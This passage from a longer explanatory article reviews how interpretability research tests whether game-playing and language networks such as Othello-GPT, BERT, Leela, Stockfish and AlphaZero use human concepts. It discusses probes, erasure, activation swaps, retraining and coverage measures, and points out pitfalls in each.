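| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

Interventions became simpler too. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc in the same way reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

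Their untrained baseline is less convincing. They report accuracies of 34–37% for a linear probe on a network with random weights, while Li and colleagues found 71–73%. Always answering "empty" would score 53%, and a properly trained probe should do at least that well, so something probably went wrong with the training or scoring. The main result doesn't depend on this baseline, because the interventions support it independently. But the true gain from training is probably smaller than the 60-odd points calculated from these figures.

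Other researchers found much the same with the new labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracies that rise from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in each of the last three. In Li and colleagues' study, the accuracy of the more flexible probe for black and white fell from 98.3% to 95.4% in the final layer. That drop, which resembles the one Lomasov and colleagues found in the late layers in chess, seems to have come at least partly from the labels, though the two Othello results come from separate studies. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

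Most people think of the pieces as "mine" and "theirs" when they play, so these concepts are not alien, although Nanda says the network seemed alien until the change of perspective made it clear. AlphaZero's designers had built the same perspective into its input, which always shows the board from the side of the player to move.

### When a low score is right

A low probe score can accurately reflect that a network has learned a human concept poorly. Li and colleagues also trained a version of Othello-GPT on roughly 112,000 games from human championships. The more flexible probe got at best 90.6% of its squares right, compared with 98.3% for the version trained on random games. The championship version was trained on far fewer games, and 5.17% of its top choices were illegal. It had probably just learned the board less well, so its lower score doesn't show that expert play requires a stranger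 representation of the board.

Low probe scores in the endgame are harder to interpret. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate as games went on, and that in the second half the network often computed all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the whole board. They suggest that it uses a shortcut when few squares are empty, such as checking what surrounds each one. Changing a disc still worked then, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network may combine the shortcut with the board. The low scores here may reflect a real difference from a person who keeps track of every disc, although a person can easily understand "this square is surrounded by my discs".

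A researcher who tries enough labels will eventually find one that a probe can read, and might then count any network as human-like. The labels "mine" and "theirs" are convincing because they are simple, work on new games and predict what happens when someone edits the activations. But whether a representation looks simple depends on which quantity we probe for. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a unit equal to the squared distance between two objects. A linear probe would read squared distance perfectly but distance only imperfectly.

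## Do interventions show that a network uses a human concept?

Neither a high nor a low probe score shows whether a network uses a concept. To find out, researchers have to change something and see whether the network behaves differently. Li and colleagues did this by editing Othello-GPT's activations to change the discs they represented. Researchers can also erase the concept from a layer, swap the activations that carry it between two inputs, or retrain the network without examples of it.

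### Erasing a concept

If a network uses a concept, removing it should make the network worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a method. They train a linear probe for the concept and then remove from the activations whatever that probe relies on. If h is the list of activations and w the probe's weights, the new activations are

h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) × w

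The probe's weighted sum is now zero for every input, so the probe can't tell inputs apart. A new probe might still find the concept elsewhere in the layer, so the researchers train another, remove its direction too, and repeat this until new probes do no better than always guessing the most common answer. The network then finishes its calculation from what remains in the layer.

Removing any directions from a layer can harm the network's performance, so Elazar and colleagues compared their results with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. In a second control, they gave the network the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its final step, to see whether losing that property could explain the harm.

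They applied this to BERT's last layer and measured how often the network still identified the word at each position. Without erasure, it was right 94% of the time.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasing (%) | Word accuracy after erasing (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
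| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read where phrases start and end much better than guessing, which is right about 59% of the time, but erasing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasing was only about 0.09. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase boundaries clearly show that probes can read information this part of the network doesn't need.

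The large drops are less convincing. The method removed 738 directions from a layer with 768 activations to erase grammatical role, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage.

The toy network from the first section shows how this can mislead. It computes z₁ = p + q and z₂ = q, where p is the bishop pair and q is an unnamed pattern, and it chooses its moves from z₂ alone. The probe for p has weights 1 and −1. Removing that direction turns both activations into q + p/2, so the bishop pair now affects the activation the network uses to choose its moves. A new probe can still partly read p, so the method also removes the only direction left, which erases all the information in the two activations. The result would suggest that the network depended on the bishop pair, although it never used it. The random control exposes the mistake here, because removing any two directions from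 two activations is just as destructive.

Something similar seems to have happened with BERT. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for grammatical role and both sets of part-of-speech tags. For two of the three, random removal did more damage than erasing the property. With the set of 45 tags, word accuracy fell to 14.6% after erasure and to 4.9% after random removal.

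They then tried gentler methods. Mean projection removes the difference between the average activations for inputs with and without a property. In the toy network, this difference lies entirely in z₁, so removing it correctly leaves the moves unchanged. In BERT, erasing the 45 tags this way reduced word accuracy to 65.4%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 93.9%. LEACE, a method that provably removes everything a linear probe could use, gave similar results. So BERT does seem to use parts of speech, but much less than it first appeared to.

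### Swapping activations between two inputs

An erasure test checks whether the network needs some information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that a swap checks whether that information is enough to produce the behaviour being studied. A swap can also test a hypothesis about how the network uses a concept.

Suppose we think that a chess network follows a simple rule: defend if the king is in danger; otherwise capture an undefended piece if there is one; otherwise improve a piece's position. Take two positions:

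- In the *base* position, the king is in danger and an enemy piece is undefended. The network defends.
- In the *source* position, the king is safe and there is nothing to capture. The network improves a piece.

The researcher runs the network on both positions, copies only the activations that supposedly carry king safety from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run finish. If the hypothesis is right, the layer now represents a safe king and an undefended enemy piece, so the network should capture the piece. The network captures in neither position on its own, so the prediction is unlikely to be correct by accident.

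Researchers call this an *interchange intervention*. *PLOT* (2026) defines its accuracy as the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output agrees with the hypothesis. If the network plays the predicted kind of move for 85 of 100 pairs, the accuracy is 85%. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that gets every ordinary answer right but doesn't give the predicted output after some of the swaps, so correct behaviour doesn't establish that a network works the way we think.

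A concept is often spread over many activations, so researchers first have to find what to swap. They train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of the same length. They then swap some entries of this list and convert the result back into activations. Researchers usually allow the map only to rotate the activations, and train it to make the swaps succeed as often as possible.

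### Retraining Stockfish without a concept

The third method changes the training data. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) used it in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* to test whether probe scores show how much a concept matters to a strong chess program. They studied Stockfish 15.1, which evaluates positions with a small neural network instead of the hand-written formulas of Stockfish 8.

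They chose six concepts, including one that was meant to be useless, whether exactly five pawns stand on dark squares. For each concept, they retrained the network from scratch without the positions in which the concept was present, which always removed less than 14% of the data. Each retrained version then played 9,000 games against a version trained on all the data, with searches 14 to 16 moves deep.

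| Concept missing from the training data | Score against the regular version (%) | Elo points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 45.5 | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one player has the bishop pair | 46.9 | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one player has a pair of rooks | 48.3 | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one player has a pair of knights | 48.6 | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.0 | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
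| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 49.7 | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The order is close to what chess books suggest. Pálsson and Björnsson also trained probes on the second layer, using a million positions from Lichess games. The probes were almost equally accurate for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although losing the concept of the bishop pair reduced the network's playing strength about twice as much. From the probe scores alone, the two concepts would have seemed equally important.

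They then calculated how well different measures based on probes correlate with the Elo loss:

| Type of probe | Accuracy on the regular network | Gain over an untrained network | Drop after retraining without the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

With only six concepts, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual test of significance, so the raw probe scores might have no real relationship with importance. They also predicted the Elo loss only slightly better than guessing the average. A formula fitted to five concepts predicted the loss for the sixth with an average error of 8.8 to 9.8 points, compared with about 10.2 for guessing the average loss of the other five.

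The drop in probe accuracy after retraining did much better, with an average error of 3.7 points for the neural network probe. But this measure requires a retrained network, and anyone who has one can measure its playing strength directly. The correlation of 0.92 is reassuring about the experiment, but probes still can't show which concepts matter unless the network is retrained.

Subtracting the untrained score didn't help at all, which is unsurprising because the difference measures what training added, not what the network uses. All six concepts are simple facts about the pieces on the board, so the baseline may be more useful for a more complex concept like king safety, which the study didn't test.

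Pálsson and Björnsson ran a separate test of whether linear probes miss information. They trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input in a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. It compressed the 768 numbers describing a board to 32 and rebuilt the board with 99.7% accuracy. The network rebuilds the board from those 32 numbers alone, so they must contain any information that can be read from the reconstruction. Yet as training went on, a linear probe on the narrow layer got worse at detecting whether White had a queen, while probes on the reconstruction approached or stayed at 100%. A neural network probe on the narrow layer followed the true trend. They acknowledge that the example is artificial, but it shows that a linear probe's score can fall while the information in a layer improves.

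The retraining results are also ambiguous. Removing every example of a concept doesn't necessarily remove the concept. The network that never saw a position in which only one player had a queen still valued the queen at only about half a pawn less than usual, presumably because it could learn most of her value from other positions. The 31.6 points therefore measure how much strength the network loses without those examples, and a network that didn't understand queens would surely lose far more. Pálsson and Björnsson also point out that removing positions may deprive the network of other, correlated knowledge. Finally, the retrained network is a different network, so its weakness shows that the concept is useful to learn, but not how the original network uses it in a given position.

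### Does Leela look ahead?

Chess players calculate by looking ahead: "I go there, she takes, and then I give mate." *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed causal study of a chess network, tests whether a Leela network does this without its external search. It examines whether the network represents, within a single pass through its layers, the move the player would make after the opponent's reply, and whether that representation affects the move it plays now.

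Jenner and colleagues began with puzzles that have one winning line, and kept 22,500 that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates with a rook on h4. They call these the first, second and third moves. Leela has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could look for the third move in the activations for h4, the square where the rook lands.

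For each puzzle, they made a second position with one small change, such as an extra piece, chosen to affect Leela's move a lot and the weaker network's move very little. They then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the changed position into the original. When they did this at layer 10 for the square where the third move lands, the average effect was large enough to reduce the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. Copying the activations for most other squares had a much smaller effect.

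The researchers also found how information about the third move reaches the first. Transformers move information between squares using *attention heads*, and each head has 4,096 numbers that determine how much information each square takes from every other. In one head, the researchers set to zero only the number that controls how much the first move's landing square takes from the third's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had much less effect.

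They trained a probe only afterwards, basing its design on that head. Given the square of the first move, the probe identified the square of the third with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. This is much better evidence than a probe score alone, because the interventions and the probe point to the same information in the same place.

The result is still limited to an unusual set of positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, up from 47% before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker when the squares differed. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they didn't test whether it compares different lines.

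Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to longer puzzles and found weaker effects for the player's fifth and seventh moves. In puzzles with two about equally good lines, disturbing the third move of one line often made Leela favour the first move of the other, which suggests it weighs alternatives. But the results depended heavily on the pattern of squares and on whether the line ended in checkmate. Cruz could also read the opponent's replies with probes, but swapping activations on the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect. Cruz says these methods can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

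Sandmann and colleagues found that look-ahead often doesn't decide the move. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranks the correct move first but the final layer ranks another move higher. When they repeated the interventions on these puzzles, they saw the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects. The look-ahead still raised the probability of the correct move, but later processing overrode it, usually in favour of a quiet move. So an intervention can show that the network uses some information even when the network plays a different move from the one that information supports.

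Sandmann and colleagues tested whether a preference for safety was responsible by pushing Leela's activations in a direction that makes it give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, as Stockfish 8 scores them. Leela then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, and random directions helped much less.

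This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves gets in the way, but weaker evidence that Leela has Stockfish's concept of a threat. The researchers found the direction by calculating which changes to the activations would alter the threat scores of the moves Leela prefers. Such a direction would exist for almost any concept that Leela's moves affect, whether or not a layer represents it. Steering may also change other things. In experiments on language models, Mueller and colleagues found that steering a feature chosen for one concept often affected several other concepts, even though each feature had seemed to respond to only one concept.

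### Can a swap succeed on a network that has learned nothing?

Interchange interventions can fail in the same way as probes if the alignment map is too powerful. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, it can match any network perfectly to any algorithm that solves the same task.

The proof relies on five assumptions:

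- It is possible in principle to list all the inputs.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some setting of its activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

These are mostly mild, at least for large networks. The basic problem is that each input produces a distinct pattern of activations, so an unrestricted map can identify which inputs the swapped parts came from and convert the result into whatever activations make the network give the algorithm's answer. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

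Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. Their language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The hypothetical algorithm finds which of the two names is repeated and then outputs the other. With a flexible enough map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

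The same results partly answer this objection, because simpler maps were enough as training went on. The largest model Sutter and colleagues tested started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most powerful map scored nearly 100% before, during and after this. Simpler non-linear maps reached that score only later in training, and the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. So the complexity of the map a network needs does seem to be related to what the network has learned. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal criterion, and even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so the map itself may have learned part of the task.

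Another check is to test a map on new inputs. When the researchers trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. A map that captures a real mechanism should work for new names, so this seems like a good test to require.

Even if researchers allow only linear maps, an intervention can mislead them. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can link unrelated features to imitate the variable that the researcher is looking for. In one experiment, the map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) still offers some support for allowing only linear maps, since it reported no known case in which a pretrained large language model carries a causally active variable in a non-linear form.

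### Interventions that create or hide an effect

Makelov and colleagues described another way a swap can mislead, the subspace illusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* summarises it as an intervention that produces its effect by activating a different pathway. Suppose a layer has an activation d that is 1 when the king is in danger and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses d. Another activation, e, is 0 in every real position, but the network would defend the king if e rose. A researcher swaps the direction that weights d and e equally.

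| | d | e |
|---|---|---|
| Base position (king safe) | 0 | 0 |
| Source position (king in danger) | 1 | 0 |
| Base position after the swap | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The network now defends, so the direction seems to carry information about king safety and to cause the defence. In normal play, though, information about the king never reaches e. Testing the parts separately exposes the problem, because swapping either d or e alone would change nothing. Wu and colleagues have published a reply to Makelov and colleagues' arguments, and the dispute is partly about what should count as an illusion.

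In this example, the swap works by pushing e to a value it never takes in a real position. Erasing hundreds of directions from BERT probably caused trouble for a similar reason, since the remaining layers had never received anything like the result. Copying activations from another real input usually disrupts the network less, but it can still create a combination of activations that no input would produce. Jenner and colleagues reduced this risk by using pairs of positions that differ only slightly.

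Interventions can also miss a concept that the network does use. Suppose two activations, a and b, are both 1 when the king is in danger, and the network defends whenever a + b is at least 1. Erasing either one changes nothing, because the other is enough. Only erasing both reveals that the network uses the concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this *overdetermination* and argues that it is common in large networks, where other components can compensate for a disabled one.

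Later layers can also recover information that was erased from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues erased information about parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than they were without the erasure. A lack of effect is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a concept, unless the researcher has checked that the concept stayed erased. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that erasing phrase boundaries may have been harmless because BERT had already used them before the last layer.

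### What a successful intervention leaves open

If an intervention has a specific effect, works on new inputs and beats suitable controls, it is good evidence that the network uses the concept in the situations tested. This is stronger evidence than a probe score, but it doesn't show what else the network uses. Suppose the toy network chose its moves from z₁ = p + q instead of z₂. Changing p would change its moves, and a researcher could correctly report that the network uses the bishop pair. But the nameless pattern q would affect the moves just as much, and no test of p would reveal it.

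For a task as simple as completing the sentence about Juana and Kristi, researchers can write an algorithm that predicts every answer and test all of it. Nobody can do that for grandmaster chess, so chess studies test one concept or mechanism at a time. Stockfish immediately gained about 80 Elo points when its developers introduced its neural network, according to Pálsson and Björnsson. The network may have weighed familiar concepts better than the old formulas did, or it may have learned distinctions that the formulas lacked. We can't determine which by retraining it without bishop pairs.

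## How much of a model's behaviour do human concepts explain?

The human concepts on a researcher's list may explain most of a network's behaviour or very little of it, even if the network uses all of them. Suppose a chess network evaluates positions by adding up 220 unrelated, equally important features, 209 of which are the concepts from the AlphaZero study. Those concepts account for 95% of the variation in the evaluation. If the network adds up 2,000 such features, the same 209 concepts account for about 10%. Probes could score perfectly on all 209 in either case.

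The real list also covers less than its length suggests. Its 93 Stockfish concepts are versions of 13 scores, calculated for different sides and phases of the game, and one of the 13 is the total evaluation. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that using a fixed list risks overlooking whatever isn't on it. Similarly, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that several concepts can each have high importance scores and together still be far from enough to explain a model's predictions.

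*Coverage* is the share of a model's outputs or performance that a given set of human concepts can reproduce. Researchers measure it by predicting the network's behaviour from those concepts, whereas a probe predicts a concept from the network.

### Predicting AlphaZero's evaluation

AlphaZero's network gives each position a value between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict this value with the formula

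predicted value = tanh(w·c + b)

Here c is a list of concept values, w is a list of weights and b is a constant, as in a linear probe. The function tanh maps any number to one between −1 and 1, and AlphaZero's calculation of the value ends with the same function. The researchers chose the weights that gave the smallest average error on 100,000 positions.

The researchers began with only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights had settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. They then used six Stockfish scores, scaled to make their weights comparable. Material was important early in training. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility rose substantially only from about 32,000 steps, when probes also began to find many concepts.

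This is better evidence than a probe score that human concepts are related to AlphaZero's judgments, because it concerns the network's output. But the weights only compare the six concepts with one another. The main text of both versions of the study reports the weights but not how well the formula fits. Suppose a network's evaluation is 0.3 × material + 0.9 × a feature nobody has named, where the two are unrelated and vary equally. With enough positions, a regression on material would give the correct weight of 0.3 very precisely. Yet material would explain only 0.09/0.90, or 10%, of the variation in the evaluation.

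### Stockfish's network and its hand-written formula

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, measured how well human concepts explain the evaluations of the chess engine Stockfish 14.1. The engine can evaluate positions with either a neural network or an older formula that adds up 13 hand-written concepts. They took 100,000 positions from a dataset generated by Leela and looked for the weighted sum of the 13 concepts that best matched the network's evaluations. They report that this sum explained less than 50% of the variation.

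The breakdown by concept implies a higher figure. A concept's *Shapley value* is the average amount it adds to r² over all possible orders of adding the concepts, so the 13 values should add up to the r² of the full set.

| Concept | Contribution to explaining the formula (%) | Contribution to explaining the network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 57.3 | 41.2 |
| Winnable (lowers the score in endgames known to be hard to win) | 14.7 | 18.7 |
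| King safety | 8.6 | 1.9 |
| Imbalance | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Passed pawns | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Mobility | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| The other seven | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Total | 100.0 | 74.9 |

The total for the formula is 100% because the formula is the sum of these concepts. The total for the network is about 75%, which is inconsistent with "less than 50%". Whichever figure is right, a substantial part of the network's evaluation remains unexplained.

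The low figure for king safety doesn't necessarily mean that the network has an alien view of the king. Pálsson and Björnsson think the network has found a better way to judge king safety, since otherwise it couldn't evaluate attacks so well. They examined positions in which the two evaluators gave opposite sides a clear advantage. The formula often overestimated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately, while the network was better at recognising forks, mating attacks and pawns that were likely to promote. Any club player knows these ideas, so at least some of what the 13 concepts miss is human knowledge that the formula expresses badly or leaves to the search.

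Playing strength gives another measure of coverage. Stockfish's old evaluation formula was built entirely from human concepts, and replacing it with a neural network gained 80 Elo points. With that gap, the version using the formula would be expected to score about 39% against the version using the network, a much closer match than the unexplained variation might suggest. However, both versions also search ahead, and the search can find a fork that the formula misses. Playing the two evaluators against each other with a search of only one move would better show what the concepts contribute by themselves.

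The same comparison shows that human concepts can be enough for superhuman play if a machine applies them to millions of positions. McGrath and colleagues note that Deep Blue and other early engines could beat world champions while relying largely on knowledge that experts had programmed. This weakens the argument that a program that beats every human must have concepts that humans lack.

### The completeness score

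Yeh and colleagues measure coverage by how much of a model's accuracy the concepts can recover:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance)

Suppose a model picks the better of two moves 90% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and using only the concepts would be right 82% of the time. Completeness is then (82 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.8, so the concepts recover 80% of the model's advantage over guessing.

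To calculate the score, Yeh and colleagues split the model at one layer. Each concept is a direction in that layer's activations, and its value for an input is a weighted sum of the activations, set to zero if it falls below a threshold. They train a small network with 500 hidden units to turn these concept values back into activations. The original model's unchanged later layers then compute an answer from the reconstructed activations.

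Both accuracies in the formula are measured against the correct answers, so it doesn't directly measure whether the concepts reproduce the model's behaviour. Suppose the model and the concepts each get 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, but make their 10 mistakes on different questions. They disagree on 20 questions, yet completeness is 1. A better measure for explaining what a model does, including its mistakes, would be how often the concepts lead to the same answer as the model.

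A low score can also be misleading, because even a score near zero doesn't show that most of what the model computes is alien. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "yes" when an odd number of yes-or-no concepts are true. If the concepts are independent and each is equally likely to be true or false, knowing all but one of them leaves the answer at 50–50. A researcher who has found 19 of 20 concepts therefore gets a completeness of 0, and finding the last one raises it to 1.

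### Models with a channel for everything else

Researchers can also build a model that has to use human concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first predict a list of human concepts, then compute their answer from those concepts alone. They were about as accurate as ordinary networks at grading arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying birds. But experts grade X-rays and tell birds apart largely by the features on these lists. The winner of a chess game doesn't depend on how anyone defines king safety, so we have less reason to expect a list of human concepts to be enough for chess.

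A bottleneck model usually loses accuracy when its list of concepts is incomplete, so many later designs add a *residual channel*, which passes on information from the input that the concepts don't contain. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose measuring how much a model depends on this channel by replacing the channel's contents with something that doesn't depend on the input and counting how many predictions stay the same.

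If 600 of 1,000 predictions stay the same, the score is 60%. The statistical bound that Debot and Marra use puts the true figure between about 56% and 64% with 95% confidence (they give 58% to 62%, which is too narrow). They found that existing models relied heavily on the channel when trained only for accuracy, and that penalising this reliance during training reduced it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tries switching the channel off at random during training, so that the model learns to rely more on the concepts.

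A model can depend on the channel even when its list of concepts is complete. In Debot and Marra's example, the model must determine whether exactly one of two concepts is true. The two concepts fully determine the answer, but a model limited to weighted sums needs the channel to compute it. One way to check for this is to train a more flexible model to predict the answers from the concepts' true values.

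Removing the part of a model's activations that concepts don't cover can make coverage look perfect without explaining anything more. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) splits a language model's activations into known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder. Without the remainder, concepts account for 100% of the activations by construction. But the model then scored about 0.31 on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most sensible of four ways to continue a text, compared with 0.36 for the version that kept the remainder. Guessing would score 0.25, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing.

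The channel's contents also tend to overlap with the concepts. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026) point out in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* that when someone corrects a concept, the channel often stays the same, so it may still carry information that fits the old value. Their model learns how the concepts and the channel vary together, and adjusts the channel when a concept changes. The overlap also makes coverage ambiguous, because if an unnamed feature tends to rise and fall with king safety, their shared variation could count as either human or alien.

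### Would random concepts do as well?

A high coverage score is evidence for human concepts only if meaningless concepts score lower. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts in image classifiers with random weighted sums of the activations and found that accuracy could still be competitive.

Suppose a layer has two activations, z₁ and z₂, and the random "concepts" are r₁ = z₁ + 2z₂ and r₂ = 3z₁ − z₂. If r₁ = 4 and r₂ = 5, then z₁ must be 2 and z₂ must be 1. The combiner, which is whatever turns the concepts into an answer, can recover the activations this way and then do what the original model does. Completeness is therefore 1, even though the concepts mean nothing.

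The same trick works in large layers. A layer may have thousands of activations that vary in only a few hundred independent directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, as many random sums as there are directions are enough to recover all the activations. A few hundred human concepts read from the same layer might therefore reproduce the model's behaviour whatever they are called.

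The obvious control is to repeat the measurement with the same number of random concepts and the same combiner. If random concepts gave 78% accuracy in the earlier example, where the human ones gave 82%, their completeness would be 0.7, compared with 0.8 for the human concepts. The human concepts' high score would then be mostly evidence that the combiner can rebuild the activations, rather than strong evidence that the model uses human concepts.

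This problem is less serious when code calculates the concepts from the board, as in the AlphaZero and Stockfish studies, because the values then can't carry other information from the activations. But enough detailed scores can still identify a position almost uniquely, and a large enough combiner could compute nearly anything from that. A weighted sum of six scores is fairly safe from this problem, unlike a large network given 209 scores. Testing the network on new positions wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a combiner that has learned to reconstruct the board from the scores can do so for new positions too.

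A combiner restricted to a weighted sum has the opposite drawback, because it can't use concepts that matter only in combination. Reporting coverage for several combiners of increasing size, with random concepts as a control for each, would be more informative.

### Why explained variance is not importance

Suppose a network rates each move by

output = 0.9h + 0.436u

where h is everything human concepts capture and u is something no player has a name for. If h and u are independent and each has a variance of 1, h explains 0.9² = 81% of the variation in the output, and u explains the other 19%. Now consider three moves:

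| Move | h | u | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 1.36 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2.24 |
| C | −1 | 2 | −0.03 |

Human concepts are enough to reject C, but only u separates A from B. Choices like the one between A and B are common in games between strong players, because both players avoid the obviously bad moves. Against a grandmaster who judged h perfectly, the network's entire advantage in evaluating moves would come from the 19%.

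Low explained variance can be just as misleading. Suppose h follows a bell curve and the network's output is h³. The best weighted sum, here a multiple of h, explains only 60% of the variation in the output. But h ranks moves in the same order as the output, so someone who knew only h would always choose the network's move. For a chess program, it therefore makes sense to measure how often a move chosen using only the concepts matches the program's move, especially when several moves look about equally good to a human.

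The same problem affects attempts to explain a network's activations. The first section described a small network in which an easy feature took up far more of a layer's variation than an equally important hard one. That example comes from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024). The network received 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd.

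To check that the network used both features, they changed its activations along the direction for one feature at a time. This could reverse the network's answers about that feature on every test input without changing its answers about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller change, as expected if it accounts for less of the variation. They also tried keeping only the directions in which the layer's activations varied most. With two directions, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but it did no better than guessing on the hard one until they kept at least four.

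The gap arose partly because the network learned the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Hard features can also take several forms inside a network, which spreads them over more directions. Features present in 10% of the examples also took up less of the variation than equally difficult ones present in half, even though the network learned both perfectly.

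In chess, this bias could make human concepts look more important than they are. Many of the concepts on the AlphaZero list are simple and come up often, while a pattern that no player has noticed is probably complicated or rare. But the bias doesn't always favour simple features. In one experiment with image networks that, like AlphaZero's network, have skip connections, shape took up more of the variation than colour, although the networks learned colour more easily. Other experiments with the same kind of network found the usual bias, so it is hard to predict which features it would favour in AlphaZero.

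In their 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues discuss a more extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A computer could use it to add up the values of the pieces as a beginner does, while its internal activity looked like noise. Human concepts would then explain almost none of that activity, even though the computer was using a human method.

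### What is in the unexplained part?

The *residual* is the part of a model's activity or output that the chosen concepts don't explain. Researchers can't tell what it contains from its size alone, so they have to look at the cases where the explanation fails.

McGrath and colleagues predicted Stockfish's score from AlphaZero's activations and examined the 0.05% of test positions with the largest squared errors, about 15 of 30,000. In all 12 of those where the error favoured White, White could capture Black's queen. They used the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, and they didn't adjust the cutoff.

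If the errors had been random, the positions would probably not have had something so specific in common. The pattern suggests that AlphaZero's activations contain information about the coming capture that Stockfish's formula leaves to its search. The large errors led to an idea that every chess player knows. But these are the most extreme errors, and the far more numerous moderate ones may have other causes. The study also used the network to predict a human formula, rather than using human concepts to predict the network. Pálsson and Björnsson's comparison of Stockfish's two evaluators is closer to a study of what human concepts miss, and familiar threats turned up there too.

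Researchers could then turn such a pattern into a new concept, add it to the list and measure coverage again on new positions. If coverage rises more than it does after adding a random concept, part of the residual was a human concept missing from the list.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) deliberately created this situation. Its models made decisions about pictures of robots, and the list of concepts left out the shape of the robots' feet. Three of the designs could pass on information beyond the listed concepts, so they could in principle have compensated for the omission. Even with the listed concepts corrected, none of the three beat an ordinary network. One of them did encode the shape of the feet but made little use of it. Finding a missing concept in a residual channel, like finding a concept with a probe, therefore doesn't show that the concept explains the model's behaviour.

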